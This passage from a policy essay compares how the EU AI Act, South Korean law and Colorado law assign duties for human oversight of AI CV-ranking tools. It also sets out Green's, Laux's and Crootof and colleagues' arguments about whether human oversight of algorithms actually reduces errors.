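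But the review happens only after someone asks for it. Suppose again that the ranker rejects 950 people a day and that 3% of the rejections are wrong, or about 142 in a five-day week. If 2% of rejected applicants ask for a review, and the wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the others, only about three of the 142 will ask. Reviewing all 19 daily requests at 20 minutes each would take more than six hours a day, and some employers will argue that this is not commercially reasonable.

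Employers that build their own ranker also have much lighter duties in Colorado than in the EU. Colorado doesn't count a company as a developer if it builds a tool only for internal use, whereas the AI Act would make it a provider with all the design duties.

The state's attorney general enforces the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. Individuals get no new right to sue, but the law sets out how courts allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). It also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so an employer that discriminates could not use a contract to shift liability to its vendor.

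For a CV ranker that an employer buys and uses for its own vacancies, the three laws compare as follows.

| Task | EU AI Act | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a working override | Vendor | Vendor, as part of ensuring supervision | No express duty |
| Explain how to oversee the ranker | Vendor | Vendor, at least in part | Vendor |
| Assign trained people | Employer | Unclear whether the employer has any duty | Employer, for the reviews that applicants request |
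| Watch for problems nobody has complained about | Employer and vendor | Vendor, and possibly the employer | No express duty |
| Look again at a rejection on request | No express duty, though the applicant can ask for an explanation | No express duty in Article 34 | Employer, where commercially reasonable |
| In force in December 2026? | No, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, since 22 January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 |

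### Green's case against oversight rules

These laws all rest on the assumption that people can oversee a system if the right party has the duty to arrange it. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws.

Policies that require human oversight have two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They over-rely on algorithms in some settings, ignore good advice in others, and are poor judges of whether a particular prediction is accurate. The second flaw follows from the first, because a rule requiring oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight doesn't work. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool on the grounds that an official will check it, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

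The evidence in earlier sections supports much of the first point, but not as a universal rule. Most people in most of the tested arrangements did not improve on a good system, but this doesn't show that people can't. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores, and one bail judge in ten beat the algorithm. The evidence still supports Green's practical point, because an agency can comply with an oversight rule without learning whether its own overseers improve on the system.

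The second point applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that only requires a human check, because the Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management. But vendors of hiring tools judge for themselves whether they have met those requirements, so a tool that ranks candidates badly could still reach employers with a CE marking, and recruiters could be blamed for its errors.

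### Justifying a system before using it

Green proposes that the law rely mainly on institutions instead of individual overseers. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It would also have to show evidence that its planned oversight will work, and run experiments if no such evidence exists. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the system only after a democratic process had approved it.

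Suppose a public hospital tests its recruiters on the ranker's past verdicts and finds, as in the earlier calculation, that their overrides add more errors than they remove. The hospital would have to look for a better form of oversight, such as reviewing only the files a tool flags, or justify using the ranker without relying on the recruiters.

The closest EU equivalent, the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, requires neither evidence that oversight works nor anyone's approval. Requiring public approval would also change who learns about a system and when. Utah's medical licensing board complained that it learned late about the state's prescription pilot, which would have been unlikely if the pilot had first needed public approval.

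The proposal has practical limits. Testing whether a hospital alarm prevents injuries is easier than testing whether recruiters protect fundamental rights, because people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like. If the vendor retrains the ranker every three months, the evidence behind an approval soon applies to an old version. A private employer also has no electorate to approve its plans. A works council might be the nearest substitute, but it represents staff rather than applicants.

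### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux, who with Ruschemeier proposed that the standard on oversight refer to current research, also has doubts about overseers but would keep them. Laux's proposal, "institutionalised distrust", borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for instance through fixed terms of office and independent courts. Citizens can trust officials because someone else can remove or overrule them.

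Laux separates overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who check it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Both may lack competence, and both may have bad incentives. The proposal has six principles for dealing with these problems:

- **Justification.** The institution shows that its overseers can do the job, ideally by testing them.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of another contract.
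- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to prevail.
- **Limited powers.** No single oversight body controls everything, and bodies of similar skill can check one another.
- **Accountability.** People can appeal against a decision or go to court.
- **Transparency.** The public learns how oversight works, how well the overseers perform and whether they use AI themselves.

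Some of these principles work against each other. An auditor who moves on after two years is harder to capture but knows less about the ranker than one who stays for ten. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives throughout, but is less sure that they will improve competence.

Laux uses the principle of collective decisions to criticise the two-person check for biometric matches in Article 14(5). If lawmakers wanted better judgements, Laux argues, they should have required a third person, because two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their views. The earlier example, in which each reviewer errs 10% of the time, partly supports this. Three independent reviewers deciding by majority would misjudge 2.8% of genuine matches and 2.8% of false ones, whereas the two-person rule fails to confirm 19% of genuine matches but confirms only 1% of false ones. The two-person rule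 may still be better for a system whose false matches lead to arrests.

Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions, but a private employer could apply several of them. It could have its internal auditors check the recruiters' overrides, change those auditors every few years, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the human resources department. Unlike Green's proposal, this doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the ranker before it is used, so the employer still chooses who checks its work unless a law or a court intervenes.

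### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that regulators should stop assuming that adding a person will fix a faulty machine. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that combining people and machines creates problems that neither has alone, such as clumsy handovers of control, so regulators should address the combined system.

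They first ask regulators to state what the person is there to do. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision needs to understand it but not to change it. In hiring, if the recruiter is there to catch mistakes, reviewing the 100 flagged files may be best, but if the aim is to respect applicants by having a person consider each of them, someone has to read all 1,000.

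They find models for regulating the whole system in American safety law:

- **Railways.** Designers of automatic train controls have to keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, and warnings may use no more than seven colours. The same agency also regulates training and fatigue.
- **Nuclear power.** After the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants for reactor permits had to show a control room designed around human abilities. The regulator's guidelines on such designs run to 563 pages.
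- **Medical devices.** Makers of some devices have to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. The guidance leaves most design choices to the manufacturer.

Crootof and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. Because it divided duties between providers and users, they wrote, "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole". The user only had to follow the provider's manual, and had no duty to train the overseer or give her authority. They also warned that a long list of abilities for the overseer might overload her or set her up for blame.

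Lawmakers have since fixed part of this through Article 26(2). But the main complaint still applies, because no party has to test whether the vendor's screen and the employer's recruiters work well together.

One of the railway rules shows how regulators could close this gap without merging the two roles. It requires companies to record their assumptions about human performance in a form that can later be compared with experience. The CV ranker's vendor might record that it assumed three minutes per file. If the employer's logs show 27 seconds, the authority would know that the vendor's test results don't apply at that employer.

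Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that their examples come from fields where failures kill people and expert agencies can write detailed rules. Preventing train crashes is also a clearer goal than protecting dignity or fairness. They accept that involving a person may sometimes not be worth the effort of regulating it properly, and that audits or a right to contest decisions may then work better.

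### The defence of the split

The best argument for the AI Act's division is that neither the provider nor the deployer knows enough to oversee the system alone. For example, the vendor of a CV-ranking system knows how often it gets scanned CVs wrong, and the employer knows how many scanned CVs come in. Estimating how many errors to expect requires both figures.

Control is divided in the same way. Only the vendor can repair the model, and only the employer can shorten a recruiter's list. A law that made the vendor solely responsible would either leave workloads unregulated, as the MDR does, or force the vendor to enforce workload limits on its customers. If the employer were solely responsible, it would have to correct software whose internals it can't access.

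This argument is a reason not to make a single party responsible. It also shows an advantage of the split over the Korean rule, under which several businesses share one undivided duty. Under the split, the authority knows to start with the vendor when an override button fails and with the employer when one recruiter has 1,000 files to review.

The division is less convincing where it doesn't follow what each party knows and controls. Laux and Ruschemeier, for example, criticise the duty on automation bias for falling on providers alone. The division is also less convincing for flexible AI agents, which Singapore's voluntary framework handles better by setting out what deployers should decide for themselves.

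The defence also does not resolve Crootof and colleagues' objection. If the provider and the deployer each hold half of the knowledge, the law has more reason to make them combine it. The AI Act requires them to exchange information, through the instructions for use and the deployer's reports, but not to test the result together.

Green's objection is the hardest to answer because it concerns whether oversight works, not who arranges it. Even if the vendor built a perfect override and the employer trained its recruiters and gave them plenty of time, the recruiters' overrides could still add more errors than they removed. Both companies might then have done everything on the Act's list. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and an authority could read that word as requiring evidence. Until one does, neither company has a clear duty to test whether the overrides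 reduce errors.
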